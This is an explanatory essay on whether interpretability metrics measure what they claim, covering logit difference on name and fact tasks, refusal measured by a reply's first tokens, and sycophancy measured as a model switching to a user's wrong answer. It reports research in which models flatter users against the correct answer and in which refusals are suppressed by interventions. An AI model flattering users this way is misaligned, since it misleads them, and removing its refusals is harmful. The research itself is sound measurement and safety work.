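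A metric in an attribution study has construct validity if its variation across the study's prompts and interventions reflects the named behaviour rather than something else, such as topic, wording or answer format. Representational measurement concerns whether the behaviour has a structure that gives the study's differences, ratios and averages a meaning. A metric can pass one test and fail the other. For example, the number of words in a reply is on a ratio scale but does not measure sycophancy. A careful ranking of replies from least to most sycophantic may be valid, but it gives only their order, so averaging the ranks would not be meaningful.

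## Single-word answers measured by logit difference

A metric comes closest to measuring the intended behaviour when that behaviour is a choice between two words. Researchers developed much of activation patching on such tasks, usually with the logit difference, which is the logit of the right word minus the logit of the wrong one. Even on these tasks, other reasonable metrics can produce different attribution maps.

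### Two tasks with one-word answers

In indirect object identification (IOI), a model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced the task in 2022 and traced it to a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes two groups of these heads: name movers, which supply the right name, and S-inhibition heads, which suppress the repeated one. The task suits this kind of research because the answer is a single token and the names, places and objects vary within fixed templates.

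There is more than one way to count an answer as right. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* puts the accuracy of GPT-2 small at 79.7%. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares only the logits of the two names, so the sign of the logit difference determines whether an answer is right. It found 640 errors in 60,000 prompts, about 1%. The studies used different prompts, but the scoring rule may explain part of the gap, since a model can give "the" the highest logit overall and still give "Mary" a higher logit than "John".

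The other standard task is factual recall, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that models retrieve such facts in the middle MLP layers while processing the last token of the subject, here the end of "Eiffel Tower".

### Why the difference became the default

The logit difference fits the way a transformer adds up its output. Let *x* be the final state of the residual stream at the last position, and let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the vectors that turn it into the logits of words *a* and *b*. Since *x* is a sum of what the components wrote,

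$$\text{logit}(a)-\text{logit}(b)=(w_a-w_b)\cdot x=\sum_c (w_a-w_b)\cdot x_c ,$$

apart from a normalization step that rescales *x*. Each component therefore makes a direct contribution that researchers can read off without patching, a method called direct logit attribution. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies it to a model that predicts the rank of an elliptic curve, a whole number that describes the curve's rational points. The attention heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the logits.

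The difference also has a simple meaning in terms of probability. Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels when one divides them, so

$$\text{logit}(a)-\text{logit}(b)=\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}.$$

The logit difference between *a* and *b* is the log-odds of *a* when those are the only two options. An attention head that raises the logits of all names equally leaves it unchanged. Zhang and Nanda give this as a main reason for preferring the logit difference, because such a head does not help pick out the right name.

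Heimersheim and Nanda add that logits are a natural unit for the effects of components. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 changes the logit difference by 1 whatever the other components have contributed, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on how probable "Mary" already was. They acknowledge exceptions, such as heads whose output depends on what earlier components wrote. Their argument is about how the network computes, so it does not settle the scale type of a trait. This hardly matters for IOI, because the whole behaviour is preferring one name to the other.

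### What other metrics respond to

The table compares the usual metrics for an IOI prompt whose right answer is "Mary", largely following Heimersheim and Nanda.

| Metric | What it responds to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | preference for "Mary" over "John" | can rise because "John" fell |
| Log probability of "Mary" | "Mary" against the whole vocabulary | levels off near certainty; also responds to heads that raise all names |
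| Probability of "Mary" | "Mary" against the whole vocabulary | depends heavily on the starting point; cannot fall below zero |
| KL divergence from the clean run | any change in the output distribution | includes changes unrelated to the task |
| Accuracy | whether "Mary" comes first | ignores changes that do not cross the threshold |

Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. In their plot for the Eiffel Tower prompt in GPT-2 medium, the rank of "Paris" jumps at about layer 15. Its probability jumps at about layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. Someone looking for the layer where the answer emerges could pick a different one from each curve.

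Accuracy is more useful for testing a finished circuit than for finding one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), for example, scores circuits by whether they make the correct continuation more probable than the incorrect one.

Some heads consistently work against the right answer. A circuit that omits them can recover the full logit difference with only about half of the helpful heads, and so look complete. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence addresses this problem by penalizing departures from the clean output in either direction, but it also measures many other changes in the output.

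Researchers can also measure divergence from the corrupted run, but then an edge may score highly for moving the output away from both runs. *What Drives Representation Steering?* therefore uses a directional version,

$$M = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{corrupted}}\,\|\,P)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P),$$

which rises as the output *P* moves away from the corrupted distribution and toward the clean one. (In that study, the clean run is the steered one.) It performed about as well as the logit difference, which the study kept as its main metric because circuit researchers already used it widely. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since they cost little once the model has run, and trust the logit difference most where they disagree.

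### Zhang and Nanda's comparison

In 2023, studies of the same task still differed in their metrics and their corrupted prompts. Zhang and Nanda compared the metrics under two kinds of corruption. One swapped key tokens for similar ones, and the other added Gaussian noise to the key tokens' embeddings, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves.

For factual recall, they used 145 pairs of prompts and GPT-2 XL. For each token, they restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and added up the effects over the layers. The table gives the total effect at the last subject token divided by the total at the middle subject tokens.

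| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped tokens | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With swapped tokens and probability as the metric, the last subject token dominates, as Meng and colleagues' hypothesis predicts. With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens have a larger total effect. The metrics probably differ because patches at the last subject token bring "Paris" into the range where its probability climbs steeply, while weaker patches leave it where probability barely changes.

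Zhang and Nanda patched each head of GPT-2 small over 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Wang and colleagues had found two "negative name movers", heads that lower the logit of the right name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by swapping names, the logit difference detected both heads, but probability missed one of them, head 10 in layer 11. Swapping had already reduced the average probability of the right name to 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than that. The head's effect was −0.022, short of the detection threshold of about −0.027. When they used noise instead, the average started at 0.13, which left more room to fall, and probability detected both heads. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the average was 0.0005, and probability detected neither head, while the logit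 difference still could.

The choice of token to corrupt affected some results more than the choice of metric did. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject, they missed most of the three name movers with every metric they used. When they corrupted the first mention and the indirect object instead, almost every technique found all three.

They recommended swapping tokens rather than adding noise because noise seemed to disrupt the circuit itself. On clean prompts, the name movers' attention to the indirect object was 0.58. With noise, it fell to 0.26, close to their attention to the subject (0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04 on the normalized scale), but only about half after noise (0.49).

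### How the scale changes rankings

Which component appears to matter more can depend on whether effects are measured in logits or probabilities, as an invented example shows. Suppose that only two words are possible, so the probability of the right one is $p=1/(1+e^{-L})$, where *L* is the logit difference. Component A raises *L* by 2, from −5 to −3, and component B raises it by 1, from 0 to 1.

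- A takes the probability from 0.7% to 4.7%, a rise of about 4 points.
- B takes it from 50% to 73%, a rise of about 23 points.

A has twice the effect of B in log-odds, but B has more than five times the effect of A in probability.

This reversal needs two starting points, since patches on a single prompt keep their order under any increasing transformation. Averages over prompts lack this protection. Suppose that A acts only on prompt 1 and B only on prompt 2:

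| | Prompt 1 (starts at −5) | Prompt 2 (starts at 0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | +2 (4.1 points) | 0 | +1 (2.0 points) |
| Component B | 0 | +1 (23.1 points) | +0.5 (11.6 points) |

Both averages are valid. The average log-odds measure how far a component shifts the model's preference, and the average probability measures how much more often the model would give the right word if it sampled its answers. Someone who wants to know how often a model misbehaves may have good reason to use probability, even though logits fit the network's arithmetic better.

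With a full vocabulary, the two metrics can disagree even on one prompt, because the probability of "Mary" then depends on the logits of all tokens, not just on the logit difference. A head that adds 1 to the logit of every name raises the probability of "Mary" but leaves the logit difference unchanged. A head whose only effect is to lower the logit of "John" slightly could rank above the first head on logit difference and below it on probability.

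### Interactions that depend on the scale

Researchers often want to know whether two components work together. A simple test compares their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects:

$$I = M_{CD}-M_C-M_D+M_0 ,$$

where $M_0$ is the metric without a patch, $M_C$ and $M_D$ are its values after patching C or D alone, and $M_{CD}$ is its value after patching both. Suppose that each component adds 2 to the log-odds and that the two together add 4. On that scale *I* is zero, so the components do not interact. In probability, again with only two possible words, the result depends on the starting point:

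| Starting log-odds | C or D alone | Both | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +10.1 points | +48.2 points | +28.0 points |
| 0 | +38.1 points | +48.2 points | −28.0 points |

From −4, C and D seem to reinforce each other. From 0, they seem to be partly redundant. Nothing about the components has changed.

Some interactions between components remain under every increasing transformation of the metric. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when a researcher disables a name mover head. If removing a backup changes nothing while the name mover works, but lowers the metric once the name mover is gone, no increasing transformation can make the two effects additive, because it can't make equal values differ or different values equal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups make up about 70% of the lost contribution to the logits, so a test that disables only the original head measures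 about 30% of its real effect. An interaction also remains if a component raises the metric in one condition and lowers it in another.

When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring MLP layers together in their factual recall experiments, using noise to corrupt the input and probability as the metric, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. This interaction may depend partly on the probability scale, whose nonlinearity could produce such an excess by itself when "Paris" starts out improbable. However, the excess was typically at least 20% across their combinations of metric, corruption and number of layers, so the nonlinearity is unlikely to explain all of it.

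### When the wrong answer falls

A logit difference can rise because its first term went up or its second went down. Suppose the model gives "John" a probability of 0.60 and "Mary" 0.01 in the corrupted run, and the clean run reverses these values. The logit difference, Mary minus John, is −4.1 in the corrupted run and 4.1 in the clean one. If a patch damages the model so badly that both names fall to 0.001, the logit difference is 0 and the normalized effect is 0.5. By this metric the patch has restored half of the behaviour, although the model is ten times less likely to say "Mary" than in the corrupted run.

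Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a particular risk in the corrupted run, where the wrong answer usually has a high probability. They advise checking the logits or log probabilities of the two answers separately. A drop in the wrong answer's probability does not always indicate damage, since S-inhibition heads help the model by suppressing the repeated name. Checking whether the right name gains probability, or at least keeps it, is more informative.

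### Agreement between metrics and variation between inputs

Metrics disagreed in GPT-2, but different metrics can also produce nearly the same map. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied the weights of single components from an instruction-tuned model into its base version and measured how much of a behaviour returned. For an instruction to reply in capital letters, they compared two metrics on Llama-3.1-8B. One was the similarity between an internal activation and a direction associated with the instruction, and the other was a KL divergence on the output. The maps were nearly identical, and the 20 highest-ranked heads and 200 highest-ranked neurons were mostly the same under both metrics.

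The two quite different measurements agree, but only on one task in one model, and neither metric was a logit difference. This may also be a favourable case, because Sun and colleagues studied only the six types of instruction for which steering along such a direction worked reliably, so they already knew that the internal metric was closely tied to the behaviour. Changing the intervention affected the results more than changing the metric. On the same instruction, patching activations identified mainly heads in the middle layers, while patching weights identified neurons in the early layers.

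Maps can also change when the metric and the task stay the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on copying a word from an earlier repetition of the same sequence, and varied only how common the words were. The study extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, removing an edge whenever doing so kept the KL divergence from the full model below a threshold. In the largest model, two circuits for words of similar frequency shared on average 38.5% of their combined edges, and two circuits for words of different frequency shared 36.6%. So changing word frequency altered the circuits only slightly more than repeating the extraction with new words of similar frequency did.

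The circuits were also largely interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared for only one frequency range, added them to the edges common to all conditions, and tested the result on every range. Depending on the model, the added edges improved accuracy on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. The extraction procedure seems to pick one of many subsets of edges that work about equally well. Different lists of edges from two metrics might likewise be two versions of the same mechanism. Researchers can check this by scoring the circuit found with one metric using the other metric.

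Prompt structure had a clearer effect in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), which traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two distinct clusters, depending on whether the prompt named the indirect object or the subject first. Studies such as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* use an equal mix of the two orders, so an average effect over their prompts may describe neither cluster well. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the study did not test whether circuits from one cluster also work on prompts from the other. The clusters could therefore be different mechanisms or, as with word frequency, different subsets of edges that perform the same function.

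## Refusal measured by the first words of the reply

Many causal studies measure refusal at the first token of the reply, because chat models tend to open their refusals in the same few ways. However, a refusal has no fixed wording, and a model can decline at any point in a reply. In indirect object identification, by contrast, researchers know both candidate words before they run the model.

### The refusal log-odds

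The metric comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a study of 13 open chat models. They consider reading the full reply the most accurate way to tell whether a model has refused, but generating replies is slow when there are many interventions to test. For each model family they therefore picked a small set *R* of tokens that usually open its refusals. For Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3, the set contains only "I", as in "I cannot". For Qwen it contains "I" and "As", the latter from "As an AI". The model processes the prompt once, and the researcher adds up the probabilities of these tokens at the start of the reply:

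$$P_{\text{refusal}}=\sum_{t\in R}p_t,\qquad M=\log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1-P_{\text{refusal}}}=\log\sum_{t\in R}e^{z_t}-\log\sum_{t\notin R}e^{z_t},$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token *t*. The softmax denominator cancels, as in a logit difference. *M* is positive when the refusal tokens hold more than half of the probability. Taking log-odds also spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1.

This metric compares *R* with the whole remaining vocabulary, whereas a logit difference compares only two words. Refusal openings missing from *R* therefore count as non-refusals. Suppose a model opens with "I" with probability 0.9, always to refuse, and a patch moves 0.5 of that probability to "Unfortunately", which is not in *R*. The metric falls from 2.2 to −0.4, although the model refuses as often as before. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes the need for a hand-made token list as a drawback of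 the method.

The opposite error is to count a helpful answer as a refusal because it opens with "I". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) checked for this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with open-ended questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The tokens chosen to indicate refusal opened the large majority of refusals and almost none of the compliant answers, which in Llama mostly began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%). Answers to technical questions tend to begin this way, but a helpful reply to a request for an opinion or a cover letter is likely to begin with "I", so the check has to be repeated for each kind of prompt.

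### Three scores for one reply

Arditi and colleagues also scored complete replies in two ways. Their refusal score is 1 if the reply contains any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "I cannot", anywhere in its text. Their safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, classifies the reply as safe. They published the first three replies below as examples where the two scores are hard to interpret. The other three are invented. The first-token column is inferred from each reply's opening word and the token set for that model.

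| Reply to a harmful or misleading request | First token | Twelve phrases | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!", then an explanation that the Earth is not flat | refusal | no refusal | safe |
| "As an AI language model, I cannot…", then an outline of the forbidden steps | refusal | refusal | unsafe |
| A "bomb" recipe made of baking soda and Epsom salt | no refusal | no refusal | safe |
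| "Sure", some help, then "I cannot continue" | no refusal | refusal | depends on the help given |
| A helpline number, without declining | no refusal | no refusal | safe |
| Random words | no refusal | no refusal | safe |

In the flat-Earth reply, the first token suggests refusal because Llama 3 begins both "I cannot" and "I'm happy to help" with "I". In the second reply, both wording-based scores count a refusal, though the model did not carry it through. The safety classifier gives the same result for a polite redirection, a useless recipe and random words, so a patch that destroys the model's ability to write would appear to make the model safer.

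These scores measure different things. A safety classifier rates the content of a reply, so it cannot detect the refusal of a harmless request, because refusing and answering are both safe. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) therefore used a safety classifier for harmful prompts and phrase matching for harmless ones.

### Phrase matching and classifiers against human labels

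The accuracy of phrase matching depends heavily on the models and prompts. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. Of the replies the list flagged, 93.0% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones. It agreed with the human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge model trained for the task reached 0.80, close to the 0.81 between the two annotators. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching did much better, with a kappa of 0.80, though a trained classifier again scored higher, at 0.93.

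A filter that searches for refusal phrases can miss refusals because of punctuation. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three models what action to take in situations such as housing assistance, varying whether the person was American or North Korean. Only Llama 3.1 refused, in 33 of 60 replies about Americans and 58 of 60 about North Koreans, a ratio of 1.76. Their original filter looked for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but 20 of the refusals, all about North Koreans, used a curved one. The filter therefore found 71 refusals instead of 91, and the ratio fell to 1.15. In an attribution study with such a filter, a component that affects only the choice of apostrophe could appear to control refusal.

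Kashif and colleagues also recommend a third category for replies that give a disclaimer and then answer. In a second set of prompts, 28 of 160 answers about Americans opened with a remark about being an AI, compared with 8 of 137 answers about North Koreans. The phrase "As an AI" is on Arditi and colleagues' list, so such answers would count as refusals.

Trained judges make their own systematic errors. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, compared a judge model with human labels on 500 replies. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe replies but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones as unsafe. All 43 opened with a clear refusal and went on to harmless text on the same topic, such as advice on prevention. Judges can remain reliable when the categories are finer. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge model agreed with human labels about equally well on whether the model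 had complied (kappa 0.857) and on the reason it gave for declining (0.860).

### "I can't" against 11,000 labelled replies

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested an opening-words metric on a much larger scale. They measured the log probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct opens its reply with "I can't", adding together the probabilities for the two forms of the apostrophe. They also generated full replies to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and labelled the replies using a language model and human review. The labels covered four kinds of refusal (direct, redirecting, selective and correcting) and five kinds of compliance. Both groups include correction, so a reply like the one about the flat Earth could count as either refusal or compliance.

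The phrase accounts for about 88% of the refusals. The metric's area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, was 0.764, so the metric puts nearly one such pair in four in the wrong order. Simply predicting refusal for every harmful prompt and for no harmless one would have worked better. The model refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts and 1.2% of the harmless ones, which gives that rule an AUROC of about 0.85 on the full set. The 0.764 comes from a smaller balanced sample, so the comparison assumes that this sample is otherwise representative.

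Habibi and colleagues also fitted a linear model that predicts the metric from 75 internal features, then looked for the predicted value that best separated refused from answered prompts. On three sets of prompts, the thresholds were −27.95, −25.71 and −28.17. A log probability of −28 corresponds to a probability of less than one in a trillion. Habibi and colleagues explain the low thresholds by saying that "I can't" is improbable even on prompts that the model refuses, but its average probability on harmful prompts was 0.63. The thresholds apply to the linear model's predictions, which were poor. On the mixed set, the thresholded predictions classified 69.6% of prompts correctly, compared with 68.0% for always predicting compliance.

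The logarithm may be part of the problem. Raising the probability of "I can't" from one in a trillion to one in a million adds 13.8 to the metric but barely changes the model's behaviour, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 adds only 2.2. Prompts that the model would never refuse can therefore dominate a linear fit or an average of patching effects. Log-odds have the same weakness when the probability is low.

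Using a phrase instead of the single token "I" excludes "I'm happy to help", but it makes the score depend on the phrase's length. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a three-token phrase has a probability of 0.51 and a six-token phrase 0.26. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which compares refusals across languages, therefore divides each candidate phrase's log probability by its number of tokens and keeps the highest value. This makes phrases of different lengths comparable, but the result is no longer the log probability of an event.

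A longer phrase does include the words that decline. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traced ten refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, in which "sorry" was the third token and "cannot", "can't" or "don't" began at the seventh. The study also read off the top candidate token at each of the model's 28 layers. "Sorry" first became the top candidate at layer 22 or 23, while the declining word first did so somewhere between layers 19 and 27 in nine of the ten refusals. These readings are not causal, but they suggest that an attribution map for the opening "I" need not match one for "cannot". Other studies score a whole stored refusal, or a coordinate inside the model, instead of an opening.

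### Training replies that fit the metric

Habibi and colleagues wanted to know which training examples make a model refuse. They took 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 100 harmless prompts paired with answers, and estimated how one training step on each pair would change the model. They first added "I can't provide this." to the start of every refusal so that the replies would match the metric.

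Training on a text that begins with "I can't" tends to raise the probability of "I can't", whatever comes next. For some features, harmful pairs shifted the refusal probability more than harmless pairs did, but this is partly because of how their replies begin. The metric can't distinguish a model that has become more willing to refuse from one that has only learned to word its refusals differently. A suitable control would use replies that begin "I can't wait to help with this" and then comply. If the metric rose just as much, the effect would come from the wording.

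Training on all 200 pairs also changed behaviour. The average probability of "I can't" on 2,500 harmful prompts rose from 63% to 98%. Refusals of 100 harmful prompts, as labelled by a judge model, rose from 74 to 97. The precision scores imply that refusals of 100 harmless prompts also rose, from about 4 to 38. On harmful prompts, the probability of "I can't" rose more than the refusal rate did (35 points against 23). This could be because the prefix also taught the model some wording, or because the two measures used different samples of prompts.

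*Do Stop Me Now* describes a more explicit version of this idea, in which developers train a model to begin every refusal with a special token. This training makes the token's probability a good measure of refusal in that model, but it is no evidence that the probability of "I can't" measures refusal well in a model without such training.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The usual contrast for refusal pairs a harmful request that the model refuses with a harmless one that it answers. The two runs differ both in how harmful the request is and in whether the model refuses, so the map cannot separate components that recognize harm from components that produce refusals. Arditi and colleagues made this overlap complete in their validation and test data by discarding harmful prompts with a negative metric and harmless prompts with a positive one, which are the cases that could have separated the two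 kinds of component.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, and that harmfulness can be read at the last token of the user's request. In a test called reply inversion, they told the model to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. An intervention that only promotes refusing words should make "No" more likely, while one that makes the request seem harmful should make "Certainly" more likely.

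In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) adapted this test. They built pairs with closely matched wording, such as a plan for growing illegal cannabis indoors and one for growing heirloom tomatoes. They used these pairs to derive a direction for each of 11 kinds of harm, removed the part shared with harm in general, and added the remainder to a model's activations on harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction for hate and harassment raised the share of requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases. The direction for illegal activity raised that share by only 5.1 points but caused refusals in 7.1% of cases.

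This is discriminant evidence in Campbell and Fiske's terms, but it is limited. With at most 100 requests, 7.1% is at most about seven replies. The 11 kinds of harm also ranked similarly on the two effects, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 depending on the model. Harmfulness and refusal seem separable but closely related, so a refusal metric will often respond to harmfulness as well.

Matched wording removes the difference in topic, but Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one, so harm and refusal still overlap. Separating the two requires harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses. Habibi and colleagues partly separated them by running their linear model on harmful prompts alone. With equal numbers of refused and answered prompts, it classified 63.9% correctly, where guessing would give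 50%. The features therefore contained some information about refusal beyond whether a prompt was harmful.

### Control vocabularies

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured harmfulness and refusal separately inside 18 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and the version trained to follow instructions. For harmfulness, they trained a linear classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts by the output of each attention or MLP block. For refusal, they converted the residual stream into logits before and after each block and calculated

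$$\log\sum_{r\in R}e^{z_r}-\log\sum_{c\in C}e^{z_c},$$

where *C* is a set of words that open compliant replies. The change across a block is its contribution to refusal, and they compared this contribution on harmful and harmless prompts. Post-training raised the total MLP contribution in all 18 pairs but did not systematically make harmfulness easier to detect. This also suggests two constructs, although the comparison changes the method along with the trait, since one score comes from a trained classifier and the other from a word list.

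A block might score highly only because it changes all logits a lot. Weng and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with 16 matched control vocabularies and divided the score for refusal words by the median control score. A ratio near 1 means that the block affects refusal words about as much as control words.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks | 1.10 | 4.20 |
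| Attention blocks | 0.77 | 1.63 |

The increase is good evidence that the MLP score is specific to this vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the vocabulary is specific to refusal. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their word list may capture habitual phrasing as well as safety behaviour. They compared it with three other lists in three models. One contained only "I", following Arditi and colleagues. The other two, with three and eight words on each side, came from an automatic search for words that distinguished refused from answered prompts within the first eight tokens of the reply. MLP blocks contributed more than attention blocks in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and list. The exception was Qwen3-8B with the eight-word list, where the MLP total was 7.16 and the attention total was 7.73. The MLP total was above 15 with every other list.

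The topic of the prompts can also enter a metric through the automatic lists. For Qwen3-8B, the refusal words included "illegal" and "instructions", and the compliance words included "sentence", "three" and "five". These words probably reflect what the two groups of prompts asked for.

Weng and colleagues also checked whether patches that changed the score changed the written replies. They patched attention outputs from harmful prompts into runs on 100 harmless ones. Refusals rose from 11 to 39 in Qwen3-8B and from 14 to 58 in Gemma 4 12B. In Qwen3.5-9B, where the patch also shifted the score, refusals stayed at 29. The shift may have been too small to change the replies, and a continuous metric alone cannot show whether a shift is large enough to do so.

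### Models that reason before replying

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before the visible answer, so the first token after the prompt belongs to the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues ran into this problem with versions of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B they had trained on chains of reasoning. Both models wrote a reasoning block before answering harmful and harmless prompts, and the researchers had to remove it to recognize refusals. A metric read directly after the prompt would hardly differ between the two runs, which makes normalized effects unreliable.

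Moving the measurement to the start of the visible answer gives a usable number with a narrower meaning. Let *x* be the prompt and *r* a possible reasoning text. Then

$$P(\text{refuse}\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(\text{refuse}\mid x,r).$$

If the researcher stores one reasoning text and patches the model at the start of the answer, the patch can change only the probability of refusal given that text, not the probability of the text itself. When the stored text already concludes that the model should decline, the probability of refusal may be close to 1 whatever the patch does. A component that contributes to refusal by making the model reach this conclusion therefore receives no credit.

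Weng and colleagues followed their two measures through the reasoning of six Qwen models. Harmfulness remained detectable throughout. The MLP contribution to refusal words was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the start of the answer. They conclude that a model can recognize harm while delaying the refusal. But the refusal words are ones that open visible replies, and they are unlikely to come next in the middle of a thought, so the same pattern would appear even if the model had settled on refusing early in its reasoning. The jump appeared with all four word lists in the two models they checked, but every list uses words from visible replies, so this agreement is evidence of reliability more than validity. With reasoning switched off, the contribution at the start of the answer was nearly as large (13.94), which also suggests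 that it depends mainly on where in the output it is measured.

To include both factors, a researcher has to let the patched model write new reasoning, several times per prompt because the text varies, and then score the answers. This captures the component's whole effect, but it takes far more compute and rules out gradient-based attribution. Patching after stored reasoning may miss much of this effect. When Weng and colleagues did this with three models, the number of refusals on 100 harmless prompts never changed by more than two.

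## Sycophancy measured as switching to the user's answer

Sycophancy is easier than refusal to reduce to a choice between two known words. A researcher can take a multiple-choice question that the model answers correctly, add a statement that the user favours a wrong option, and compare the logits of the letters for the correct option and the user's option. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* to look for the attention heads behind sycophantic agreement, which they define as changing an otherwise correct response to match the user's position. Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they repeated most of the work on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

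### From question to metric

The questions come from 15 science, medicine and engineering subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options each. The plain prompt contains the question, the options and an instruction to answer. The opinion prompt adds a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is wrong. Chen and colleagues call this the deceptive prompt, although it does not involve deception by the model. For both prompts, the researchers write the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token should be a letter.

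A question has to pass four screens:

1. The model answers it correctly with the plain prompt.
2. When the researchers swap the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, leaving the texts in place, the model follows the correct text to its new letter. It has to do so for each of the three wrong options.
3. The model also follows the correct text when the researchers swap the texts and leave the letters in place, again for each wrong option.
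4. At least one wrong option, stated as the user's opinion, gets a higher logit than the correct answer.

The swaps remove questions on which the model has memorized a letter or favours a position. If several wrong opinions succeed, the study uses the one that ends up furthest ahead of the correct answer.

The metric is the logit difference $M = z_a - z_w$, where *a* is the correct letter and *w* is the user's letter. The researchers patch activations from the plain run, which serves as the clean run, into the opinion run. They normalize the effects as in the Colosseum example, dividing by the difference in *M* between the two unpatched runs.

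The model usually goes on to write the letter with the highest logit. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) checked this in 13 models with similar prompts. The two letters matched on at least 98.5% of prompts in every model except two base models, which sometimes wrote no letter. The paper did not test whether a longer reply would reach the same answer. A model that would have written "Many people think so, but it is helium" cannot do so when its reply already begins with "I believe the answer is (".

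### The label-swapped control

Many heads unrelated to sycophancy can score highly on this metric. The answer changes between the two runs, for example from D to B, so any head that helps produce the answer letter will carry different information in each run.

Chen and colleagues therefore added a run in which the correct answer's letter changes but the user gives no opinion. For example, if helium is the correct answer and is labeled D, and hydrogen is a wrong answer labeled B, they swap the two labels, so a model that tracks the content now answers B. They patch from the plain run into this label-swapped run and compute the same normalized effect. A head that carries the model's answer should matter in both comparisons, while one that carries the user's opinion should matter only in the comparison that includes an opinion.

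They first patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. In the label-swapped run, the effect stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. In the opinion run, it began to rise around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

Patching heads one at a time separated them into two groups. After layer 16, a head's effect in the opinion run correlated strongly with its effect in the control (r = 0.85), so these late heads seem to retrieve answers of any kind. Up to layer 16, the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, had large effects only in the opinion run.

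The low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The boundary is the last layer where the control effect stays below 0.1, so early heads could hardly have large control effects, and a quantity that barely varies cannot correlate strongly with anything except by chance. Some early heads have large effects in one comparison and almost none in the other, which is stronger evidence. Classifiers trained on the opinion heads' outputs support the same reading, since they could decode the user's wrong answer in the opinion run but not the correct answer in either run.

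Replacing the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads with their plain-run values cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The effect was spread across more heads in the other models, where replacing ten cut the share to 18.6% (Mistral) and 23.0% (Gemma).

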